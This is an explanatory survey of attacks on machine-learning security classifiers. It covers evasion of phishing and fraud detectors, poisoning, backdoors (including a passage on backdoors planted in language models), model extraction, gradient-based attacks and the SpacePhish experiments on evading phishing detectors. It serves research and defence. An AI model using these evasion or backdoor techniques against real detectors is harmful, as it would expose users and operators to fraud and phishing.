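# Adversarial examples, backdoors and feature extraction as attacks on machine-learning models used for security

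## How a security classifier works and where it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Many of these systems are used for security. A mail provider uses a model to separate phishing from ordinary mail, a bank scores each payment for fraud, and an identity-check firm tests whether the face in front of a camera belongs to a live person. Such a model is called a security classifier, or detector. It scores an input as malicious or legitimate so that a system can block it, allow it or send it for review. An attacker can make a detector fail by changing the input, by corrupting the model's training data, or by finding out which properties of the input the model uses and working around them.

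*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against machine-learning models to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks make similar mistakes after changes too small for a person to see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes a taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

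How much of this describes what criminals do is disputed. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and company engineers, argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to the attacks academics study.

### From a web page to a decision

A thief might put a phishing page, such as a copy of a bank's login page, at a web address he registered last week. A security product that checks the page starts with a raw object made up of HTML, images and an address. A model cannot calculate with this object directly, so a program first turns it into numbers, such as the age of the domain in days. This step is called feature extraction, and each number is a feature. The model combines the features into a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold to determine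 what action to take. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture that shares its title with the earlier survey, Biggio (2025) writes this chain for a malware detector as x = φ(z), followed by the test f(x) ≥ θ, where z is the object, φ the extractor, x the list of features, f the model and θ the threshold.

Some detectors learn their feature extractor rather than using one written by hand. For example, a deep network that takes a screenshot as input computes its own intermediate features from the pixels, and even its developers may not know what those features represent.

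After the system blocks or allows a page, someone eventually learns what the page really was, because a customer reports a theft or an analyst examines it, and that verdict becomes a label. Phishers change their pages and an old model gets worse, so the operator retrains the model on newly labelled examples, which come to include the attacker's own pages. The commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined has such a loop. It blocks or allows pages automatically based on its confidence score and sends those it is uncertain about to human analysts, whose answers improve the system.

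### A toy phishing scorer

An invented phishing detector with three features can show most of what can go wrong. It adds 2.0 to a page's score if the domain is new, 2.5 if the page displays a brand name that does not match the domain, and 1.0 if the page has a login form. It also adds a bias of −3.5, which keeps the scores of ordinary pages low. The total, s, is called the logit, and the detector converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The thief's page has all three features, so its logit is 2.0 and its probability of being phishing is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks it.

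Now the thief blurs the bank's logo, as real phishers do. A hurried customer still recognises the bank, but the extractor can no longer read the name, so the logit loses the 2.5 points and falls to −0.5. The probability falls to 0.38, and the page goes through. The model's arithmetic is correct, but the extractor has given it a wrong description of the page.

The thief's other options are worse. Removing the login form would give the page a logit of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73, which is still over the threshold, and the page could no longer collect passwords. An older domain would bring the logit to zero and the probability to 0.5, exactly at the threshold. A feature's value to an attacker therefore depends on its weight, how hard it is to change and whether the fraud still works afterwards. Biggio gives a similar example for a spam filter in which some words lower the score. An email's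 score drops from +6 to −1 after the spammer misspells two suspicious words and adds "campus", a word typical of legitimate mail.

The operator might respond by lowering the threshold to 0.35, but this would also block the login page that an honest start-up put online last week. That page has a new domain, a login form and no mismatched brand, so it also scores 0.38. It would be a false positive, meaning a legitimate input that a detector flags. No threshold can separate the two pages, because the model receives the same three numbers for both. The operator needs a new feature, perhaps one that registers an unreadable logo.

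### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

False positives matter a great deal because almost everything a detector checks is legitimate. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. A model that passes every payment is 99.9 per cent accurate but stops no fraud. A useful detector that catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 400 honest payments is less accurate, at 99.58 per cent. If an attacker then gets half of those 80 frauds through, accuracy falls to 99.54 per cent, and a bank that watched only this figure would probably miss the attack.

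Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of fraud that the detector catches, which fell from 80 per cent before the attack to 40 per cent after it. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 480, or about 17 per cent. Each threshold gives a different pair of values. The area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, called the PR-AUC, measures how well a model ranks rare fraud above legitimate cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that ranked these payments at random would score about 0.001, the share of fraud among them.

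The more familiar ROC curve plots the share of fraud caught against the share of honest cases wrongly flagged. The area under it is usually just called the AUC. In the example, only 0.4 per cent of honest cases are wrongly flagged, which looks excellent, but five in six alarms are false.

### Where each attack enters

A recent survey in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they occur. These stages apply to the phishing detector as follows.

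| Stage | What an attacker can do there | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Raw object and feature extraction | Change the page so that its features look harmless | Evasion |
| Score and action | Send in test pages and record the answers | Model extraction |
| Labelling | Get malicious pages into the records as legitimate | Poisoning |
| Retraining | Plant examples that tie a chosen mark to the verdict "legitimate" | Backdoor |

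In machine-learning research and in NIST's taxonomy, evasion usually means changing a malicious input at the time of use so that a trained detector lets it through. Security engineers use the word more broadly, for any way of getting past a detection system. Apruzzese and colleagues would prefer to keep it for the attacker's goal, which an attacker could also reach by tampering with the training data.

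The altered input is an adversarial example. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* formally defines the term with three conditions on an original input x and a changed version x′ = x + δ: the true label stays the same, the model classifies x correctly, and it misclassifies x′. The page with the blurred logo meets all three. Many researchers use the term only for inputs that an algorithm has found, often by following the model's gradient, within a perturbation budget ε that limits how much the attack may change each feature. Tekeste and colleagues include such a constraint in their definition. The choice of definition affects any count of attacks, since a log full of blurred logos contains many adversarial examples in the broad sense but possibly none in the narrow one.

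The change also does not have to be tiny. The convention of keeping changes imperceptible comes from image research. People rarely look at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can alter many of them as long as the program still runs.

Poisoning is corrupting the data a model learns from. Suppose phishers get enough mismatched-brand pages labelled "legitimate" in the toy detector's records that retraining cuts that feature's weight from 2.5 to 0.4. The thief's original page, with the logo still on it, then scores −0.1, which converts to 0.48, and passes. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model overall from poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs. They also describe a "clean-label" version for attackers who can submit examples but cannot choose the labels, as when a shared malware service labels files with antivirus tools. The real cases they describe,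 including mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, all involve models that the operator kept updating on new input.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning the training data, though a dishonest supplier could also deliver a model that already contains the rule. In the toy detector, it might be a fourth weight of −3.0 for some meaningless mark in the page's footer. The thief's page with the mark scores −1.0, or 0.27. Every page without the mark scores as before, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the input that carries the trigger, and the NIST taxonomy lists no other attack that requires both.

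Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. If the toy detector returns probabilities, an attacker can copy it with four queries. A page with none of the features reveals the bias, and one page for each feature reveals the weights. Larger models are far harder to copy, so an attacker usually settles for a model that behaves much like the original. Vassilev and colleagues treat the copy mainly as a means to other attacks, since the attacker can study it at leisure and use it to prepare them.

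"Feature extraction" has two meanings here. It normally refers to the step in which a detector turns a page or a payment into numbers. It can also refer to an attacker finding out which of those numbers affect the detector's decision. A thief who learns that the brand name carries the most weight has done this second kind of feature extraction, even if he has no copy of the model and doesn't know the exact weight.

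### Changing numbers and changing real things

An attack in a research paper can directly change the numbers a model reads, but a real attacker has to change the object they come from, such as a web page. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes how the feature space, which contains the numbers, relates to the problem space, which contains the real objects. The extractor converts objects into numbers, and in general this conversion cannot be reversed, because many pages share the same set of features and some sets of features correspond to no possible page. An attacker working with images can largely get around this by tracing the gradient back to the pixels. This often isn't possible with software, so the attacker has to search for a real modification whose features are close to the ones he wants.

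That search has limits, which Pierazzi and colleagues group under four headings. For a phishing page they come out roughly as follows:

- Available transformations: the thief can edit his own page but not the bank's domain.
- Preserved semantics: the page must still collect passwords.
- Plausibility: it must still look right to a person.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever clean-up the system performs before the model sees the page, such as resizing or sharpening an image.

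Changing a real object also tends to change features the attacker did not mean to alter, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A thief who switches to an older domain may also get a different hosting company and certificate, and a detector that uses more features could pick up either change. Attackers cannot change some features at all. A loan applicant can alter his declared income, which makes it a mutable feature, but he cannot alter his credit bureau record.

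Opinions differ on how much protection all this gives. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats the gap between the two spaces as a serious barrier, and adds that published attacks on such detectors fail to check whether the altered traffic can still do harm. But Pierazzi and colleagues, experimenting on a collection of 170,000 apps, built altered Android malware that got past both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. For software, at least, the gap seems to add engineering work rather than prevent attacks. Few researchers had done that work at the time. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those altered only the features, not real files. A success rate from such a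 paper is an upper limit on what the same method would achieve with real files.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its learned weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box tests chiefly as a way to measure the worst case, and black-box attacks as more practical. If the toy detector returns its probability, the thief sees that blurring his logo lowers it from 0.88 to 0.38. If it returns only "blocked" or "allowed", he can't tell a change that gets him halfway to success from one that does nothing. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

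The term "black-box" also exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that attackers must have some idea of the kind of features in use, or their changes will have no effect. For example, recolouring the login button doesn't affect a detector that doesn't use colour. Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found an attacker without the training data described as "white-box" in one paper and much the same attacker described as "gray-box" in another. They suggest describing the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero for every component of the system, rather than for the model alone.

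The last point matters because criminals face whole systems and often get no feedback from them. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system *invisible* when the people whose behaviour it judges cannot tell whether, when or why it has acted. Their main example is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers that check in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal activity and forbidden content. A spammer whose post disappears does not know which layer caught it. A separate response stage chooses between banning the user, removing the post, demanding a CAPTCHA and waiting, so the same post may be treated differently on different days. The automation layer also stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box methods depend on.

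The commercial phishing detector is nearly as opaque. To learn how it classifies his page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page with it and wait to see whether the page appears on a blocklist. There is no obvious way to get the 1,000 quick answers that a laboratory attack might need. The detector is still not safe, because a phisher can blur a logo without querying it.

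### Attacking a model and deceiving a person

A criminal who uses a language model to write a scam email is deceiving a person, not attacking a model. Apruzzese and colleagues put such uses of AI in a separate field, "offensive ML", and set them aside. The distinction depends on whether a person or a model made the error. A clerk who pays an invoice because a faked voice on the telephone sounded like her director has made the error herself, but when an automated face check accepts a deepfake, the error is the model's. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly count as evasion the masks and deepfakes that fraudsters presented to the identity service ID.me. A scam email also becomes an attack on a model if the sender rewords it, by hand or with software, until the spam filter lets it through. Phishing pages usually have to get past a detector and then convince a customer. Figures on AI-written scams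 or on losses to deepfakes therefore cannot, by themselves, show how often criminals attack detectors.

Evidence about these attacks comes in several kinds, which support different conclusions. A theorem shows what is possible under its assumptions. A laboratory experiment shows that an attack works on a particular model with a particular, often generous, degree of access. Only a fifth of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed experimented on real machine-learning systems. A test of a commercial product shows that an attack works on a real system, but only for that product at that date. Researchers run these tests, and Vassilev and colleagues note that several such demonstrations against malware and email products led to no attacks in the wild. Logs of live systems record what attackers try, but they are weakest on the attacks that succeed completely. For example, a search through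 pages that a detector marked as uncertain will miss any page that it confidently passed. The page alone also rarely proves whether its maker used an algorithm or a guess. Case reports establish that something happened at least once, but they over-represent fraudsters who got caught. Surveys of practitioners record what defenders have noticed and what worries them, which may be a poor guide to how often an attack designed to go unnoticed occurs.

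## The theory of why small changes and hidden triggers work

The thief with the blurred logo got past the toy detector by changing one feature completely. An attacker can also fool a detector with many features by changing each of them only slightly. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a linear model, which adds up weighted features as the toy detector does.

### How small changes add up

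Let the logit be s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where b is the bias, and let the attacker move each feature by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Moving feature i by δᵢ changes the logit by wᵢδᵢ, which cannot exceed ε|wᵢ| in size. An attacker who wants the lowest possible score therefore moves every feature with a positive weight down by ε and every feature with a negative weight up by ε. The logit then falls by

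ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m,

where m is the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. The budget for each feature stays the same however many features there are, but the fall in the score grows with n.

Suppose a phishing detector has 1,000 features with a mean absolute weight of 0.05, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.005 on average, but together they can lower it by 5. That is enough to take a page from +3 to −2, or from a 95 per cent probability of phishing to 12 per cent. If the attacker can change only 20 features of average weight, the logit falls by just 0.1, to 2.9. To bring it to zero, those 20 features would need a mean absolute weight of 1.5, thirty times the average. Restricting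 which features an attacker can change can therefore help a great deal, provided those features don't account for most of the total weight. Later experiments on fraud and credit models measure how much it helps.

Random noise does far less damage than a chosen change of the same size. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel and the logit typically shifts by about 0.16. A detector can therefore cope well with noisy data and still be easy to attack. For the same reason, training on noisy examples gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way, it still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial images.

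Images are an extreme case, because an attacker can edit every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of them. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99 per cent, although a person could still read the digits.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights from input to score, so the attacker uses its gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output for input x is when the true label is y and the model's parameters are θ. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each feature of x increases. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

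x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker finds the direction in which changing each feature increases the error, then moves every feature by ε in that direction. This is exactly the best attack derived above if the detector is linear, but only an approximation if it is a network, because the gradient may change as the features change.

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

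xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here t counts the steps and Π is the projection, which moves the input to the nearest permitted point if a step takes it outside the budget. When the budget limits each feature separately, the projection cuts any change larger than ε back to ε.

Nobody can usually prove that such a search has found the worst input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They then applied the method to defence, through adversarial training. At each stage of training they attacked the current model and trained it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that it minimised the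 worst loss the attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Their best network for handwritten digits stayed more than 89 per cent accurate under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46 per cent. Adversarial training helps, but it did not come close to solving the problem even for small pictures.

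Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. If the explanation were right, a network should behave almost linearly between a normal image and its adversarial version, but the networks tested were less linear in that direction than in a random one. The linear bound is still exact for a logistic model like the toy detector. For deep networks, linearity is probably only part of the explanation, even though attacks based on it work.

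### Why an attack on one model works on another

Both gradient methods need the model's parameters, which a phisher attacking a commercial product does not have. Biggio and Roli describe the usual workaround, in which the attacker gathers data similar to the detector's training data, trains a substitute model on it, attacks the substitute and sends the resulting inputs to the real detector. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to make it.

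The linear case shows why a rough substitute can be enough. Suppose all 1,000 weights of the real detector have a size of 0.05, and the substitute has the right sign for 900 of them. With a budget of 0.1, those 900 features lower the logit by 4.5, and the other 100 raise it by 0.5. The net fall of 4 takes the page's logit from +3 to −1. Even with 200 signs wrong, the logit would fall to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same direction of attack works on many of them. They trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starting points and combined their outputs. The combination misclassified 91.1 per cent of images made to attack all twelve networks, and 87.9 per cent of images made to attack only one. Models of different kinds shared fewer errors. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier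 both misclassified an image, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has learned.

A criminal can train a substitute model only on data he can get. Anyone can collect phishing pages and ordinary websites, but other people's payment records are private, so adversarial examples made on a substitute should transfer more easily to a phishing detector than to a bank's fraud model.

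### Features that predict well and break easily

Similar weights would explain transfer, but not why models rely on such fragile signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many patterns in the data predict the label well even though people can't see them and an attacker can easily change them. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label.

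"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that computes a number from the input, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above some positive number γ even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this condition is *non-robust*. In a hypothetical example, most phishing pages in a training set come from kits that compress logos in the same way, leaving a faint pattern in the pixels. The pattern would predict phishing very well, but a phisher could remove it by saving the image again.

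In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly every label looked wrong. A new model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In another version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, for example turning every dog into a cat, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new model still classified 43.7 per cent correctly. Since people could see nothing in the pictures that matched the labels, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny changes themselves contained information about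 the classes.

This would also explain why attacks transfer between models, because separately trained models would pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the ones that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to attacks designed for another network.

Several researchers disputed this interpretation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the altered pictures also contained faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy he examined. Leakage does not account for the rest, and it seems a poor explanation for the fixed-rule version, where a model that relied on visible features would learn to associate them with the wrong classes. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a more basic objection. He trained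 a model on a completely mislabelled set without altering the inputs, and it too did well on correctly labelled data. He saw the original experiment as a case of learning from another model's errors, so its success need not depend on anything special in the perturbations.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but point out that Nakkiran's were made not to transfer and that a new model could not learn the classes from them, as their own theory would predict.

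In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are really useful. They trained models on robust features, non-robust features and normal pictures, using four training methods, three of which did not use labels. On CIFAR-10, models trained on robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the normal performance under every method, while those trained on non-robust features fell to 31 per cent under the worst. Li and colleagues see non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one training method. They also found that attacks transferred poorly between models trained by different methods.

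Most of this debate doesn't change the practical problem for a security classifier. Operators usually train detectors on labelled examples, and Li and colleagues also found that the fragile features work in that setting. If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the weakness, because the fragile features will predict well in the new data too.

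### What a backdoor adds to training

An evasion attack exploits whatever a model has already learned. A backdoor attacker has the model learn something extra. Let T(x) be the input x with a trigger added and let t be the label the attacker wants, such as "legitimate". The model he is looking for minimises

average of L(θ, x, y) on clean data + λ × average of L(θ, T(x), t) on triggered data.

The clean term keeps the model correct on normal inputs, the triggered term makes it wrong when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the clean term, a detector that let every input through would satisfy the objective perfectly, but its operator would soon notice. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) expresses the same two requirements as error rates. The backdoor must rarely fail to fire on a triggered input and rarely fire on any other.

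A dishonest supplier can minimise this sum directly. An attacker who can only poison the data adds triggered examples labelled t, and the operator's normal training then minimises a weighted version of the sum. If the poisoned examples make up a fraction q of the data, the clean term has weight 1 − q and the triggered term has weight q. Later experiments show how small q can be.

Accuracy on a clean test set reflects only the clean term, so it cannot reveal the backdoor. On a page without the toy detector's footer mark, the model multiplies the hidden weight by zero, and the test would give the same result if that weight were −300. Retraining on clean pages doesn't change the weight either, because its gradient is multiplied by the feature's value, which is zero on those pages. In a deep network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so further training may disturb the hidden rule. The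 operator also cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger were a pattern of 40 marks, each present or absent, there would be about a trillion possible patterns.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, an operator cannot find a backdoor even by examining the model with better tools. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells them how to alter a few insignificant digits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

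One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, so the bank cannot detect the backdoor by testing the model, however many tests it runs. An expert who read the model's code might still notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

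Their other main construction, for networks whose first layer has random weights, withstands full inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. However, the key is easy to steal, because the company activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it.

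These results show what is possible in principle, but a working fraud would face further obstacles. Most neural networks adjust their random starting weights during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the fully hidden backdoor would survive that. The signature version can survive further training, but a signature usually takes hundreds of bits, which may not fit in a short loan form.

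The proofs also concern a supplier who controls the training, so they do not show that a criminal who only adds poisoned examples to the training data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this was probably not possible, because statistical defences can detect traces that poisoned examples leave in a model.

In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko argues for a related limit. If a training procedure can install a hidden rule from labelled examples alone, it is also a method for learning that rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule. A rule too hard for this defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the rule was easy to learn, the attackers'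 models applied it correctly to 86 to 94 per cent of new inputs, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. With a rule based on a lattice problem, both sides did no better than guessing.

This result is of limited use to a bank because it assumes that the defender already has many triggered inputs and knows which they are. A fraudster who has used a trigger on three loans has left only three examples, and the bank may not have recognised any of them. The result also covers only rules that enter through the labels, so it excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has designed around a secret key.

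### A guarantee and its measure of distance

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a defence that makes it unnecessary. In randomized smoothing, the operator adds random noise to an input several times, scores each noisy copy and uses the average:

g(x) = average of f(x + η), where η is random noise.

Suppose a model gives each number x a score between 0 and 1, and the score is smoothed by averaging it over random noise spread evenly up to 10 units on either side of x. If an attacker moves x by 1 unit, the old and new ranges of noisy values share 19 of their 20 units, so the averages can differ by at most one twentieth, or 0.05. This holds for any model, including one with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs with many features. If two inputs are much closer together than the scale of the noise, σ, their smoothed scores are almost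 the same.

Adding noise lowers the model's accuracy, because noise that hides an attacker's change also hides genuine detail. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen distance, so an attacker who knows σ can make a larger change if nobody would notice it.

For images that is a real obstacle, because a small distance between the pixel values of two pictures usually means they look alike, and a large one is often visible. Mądry and colleagues chose their permitted changes for this reason, though they admit better measures of visual similarity are needed.

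Payments and web pages lack this link. When the thief blurred his logo, the brand feature went from 1 to 0, the largest change it can make, and the customer hardly noticed. If a payment's country is stored as a number, the distance between two countries depends only on how somebody numbered the list. Adding noise to that number produces either a meaningless value or a different country. Features also depend on one another. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of debt-to-income ratios in credit scoring, where changing one figure without the others produces an impossible or suspicious application. A smoothed fraud model's guarantee would still be mathematically valid, but it would cover many changes that no fraudster could make and leave out some that he could make easily.

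### What the attacker pays

None of these results includes the attacker's costs. The perturbation budget treats all features alike, so the fast gradient sign method changes a feature that is free to alter and one that costs £500 by the same ε. The cryptographic proofs measure difficulty in computing steps, which matter little to a thief whose main expense is recruiting someone with a clean credit history. He would want to minimise the total cost of his changes while ensuring that his phishing page still passes the detector and collects passwords, and he would give up if that cost exceeded what the page was likely to earn.

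The attacker can blur the logo in a few minutes, but to get an older domain he has to buy one or wait for his own to age. He could also hire a specialist to build a substitute model and run a gradient attack on it. If that cost £2,000 and brought in an extra £50 per page, he would need 40 pages to break even before the operator retrained the detector, whereas blurring the logo would be worth the effort from the first page.

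## Laboratory attacks on phishing and voice-clone detectors

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), which reports the most thorough experiments on phishing detectors, argues that phishing is a cheap, high-volume business and that a phisher will rarely invest much in beating a detector. A page that gets through is useful only until it is blocklisted, and its visitors still have to enter their passwords. An earlier team needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to reverse-engineer a detector that runs on the user's computer, and an operator can undo such work by retraining the model. *SpacePhish* therefore compares cheap changes to a page with stronger attacks that few phishers could afford.

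### Three places to interfere with a phishing detector

An attacker can interfere with a phishing detector at three points between the web page and the score. He can change the page itself, which any phisher can do because he owns it. He can tamper with the feature extractor so that it reports, for example, a shorter web address than the real one, although the result still has to pass the system's consistency checks. Or he can rewrite the list of features just before the model scores it, when the model would accept even an address length of zero. The second and third methods require write access to the detector.

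Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan use this scheme to defend older studies that altered only the feature values. Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised such studies because some sets of features couldn't come from any possible page, but an attacker who can write to the feature list doesn't need such a page. The defence is logically sound, but it assumes a very unusual phisher, because someone who can rewrite a detector's features could probably rewrite its verdict too.

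The experiment used two public collections of web pages, δPhish and Zenodo. δPhish has 5,511 legitimate pages and 1,012 phishing pages. The researchers took 2,000 of each kind from Zenodo. They trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, which works like the toy detector; a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees; and a convolutional neural network. Each model used 35 features of the web address, 22 features of the page's HTML, or all 57. Across the two collections, this gave 18 detectors, and the researchers retrained each one 50 times on different random samples.

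They then altered 100 phishing pages from each collection, all of which the best detector had caught. In the simpler attack, the phisher knows that the length of the address and the mix of links probably matter, but knows nothing about the model and gets no feedback. He shortens the address and alters the links in ways visitors are unlikely to notice. A better-informed phisher also knows the thresholds at which the extractor treats these features as suspicious. The table shows the percentage of phishing pages that detectors using all 57 features caught when the attacker targeted both the address and the HTML.

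| Detector and collection | No attack | Cheap page change | Page change, thresholds known | Tampering with the extractor | Rewriting the final features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, δPhish | 86 | 36 | 63 | 32 | 0 |
| Random forest, δPhish | 95 | 77 | 92 | 86 | 0 |
| Neural network, δPhish | 95 | 84 | 87 | 82 | 4 |
| Logistic regression, Zenodo | 98 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Random forest, Zenodo | 97 | 94 | 94 | 21 | 3 |
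| Neural network, Zenodo | 97 | 94 | 83 | 99 | 15 |

The abstract of *SpacePhish* reports damage of 3 to 10 per cent from realistic attacks, which understates these figures. Logistic regression lost 50 percentage points on one collection and 66 on the other under the low-effort attack. The random forest lost 18 points on δPhish.

The abstract also calls some detectors "immune", based on the random forest's result on Zenodo. Its average detection rate fell by three points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). But the standard deviation across the 50 retrained versions was 17 points. Since no version can catch more than 100 per cent, some must have done far worse than the average, and an operator who deploys a single version could end up with one of those.

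Knowing more didn't always help the attacker. The phisher who knew the thresholds did worse against all three δPhish detectors than the one who guessed, perhaps because he changed only as much as he thought necessary. Guessing could also make a page easier to detect. Shortening the address raised the share of pages caught by one address-only random forest from 56 to 84 per cent, perhaps because one of its features records whether an address comes from a well-known shortening service.

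The defence in this experiment was to remove the features that an attacker is likely to change. A random forest that ignored the address caught 84 per cent of the altered δPhish pages, compared with 77 per cent for the full version. But its detection of unaltered phishing fell from 97 to 94 per cent, and its false alarms rose from about 10 to 60 per 10,000 legitimate pages. On Zenodo, the reduced detector caught fewer of the altered pages than the full version (88 per cent against 94), and its false alarms rose from about 70 to 250 per 10,000.

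### When a cheap change works much better

The better models' modest losses depended on which easy changes the researchers had tried. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) extended the experiment with 37 new changes to the HTML and six to the address. One added a large block of content that the browser never displays. It reduced detection on δPhish from 95 to 4 per cent for the full random forest and from 95 to 22 per cent for the neural network. The random forest that used only the HTML caught nothing. Changes that visitors could see, such as a different font colour, mostly had little effect.

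This phisher still had no access to the detector and sent it no queries, but he would have needed luck to pick a change that worked. Of ten invisible changes tried against the full random forest, one nearly eliminated detection and another halved it. A third lowered it to 86 per cent, and the other seven left it between 93 and 100 per cent. The best change cut confidence from about 0.9 to 0.02 in two models from an industry evasion competition, but had no useful effect on four others. A phisher who never learns why a page failed could not easily tell which change to keep, though he could put up several versions and see which ones attracted victims.

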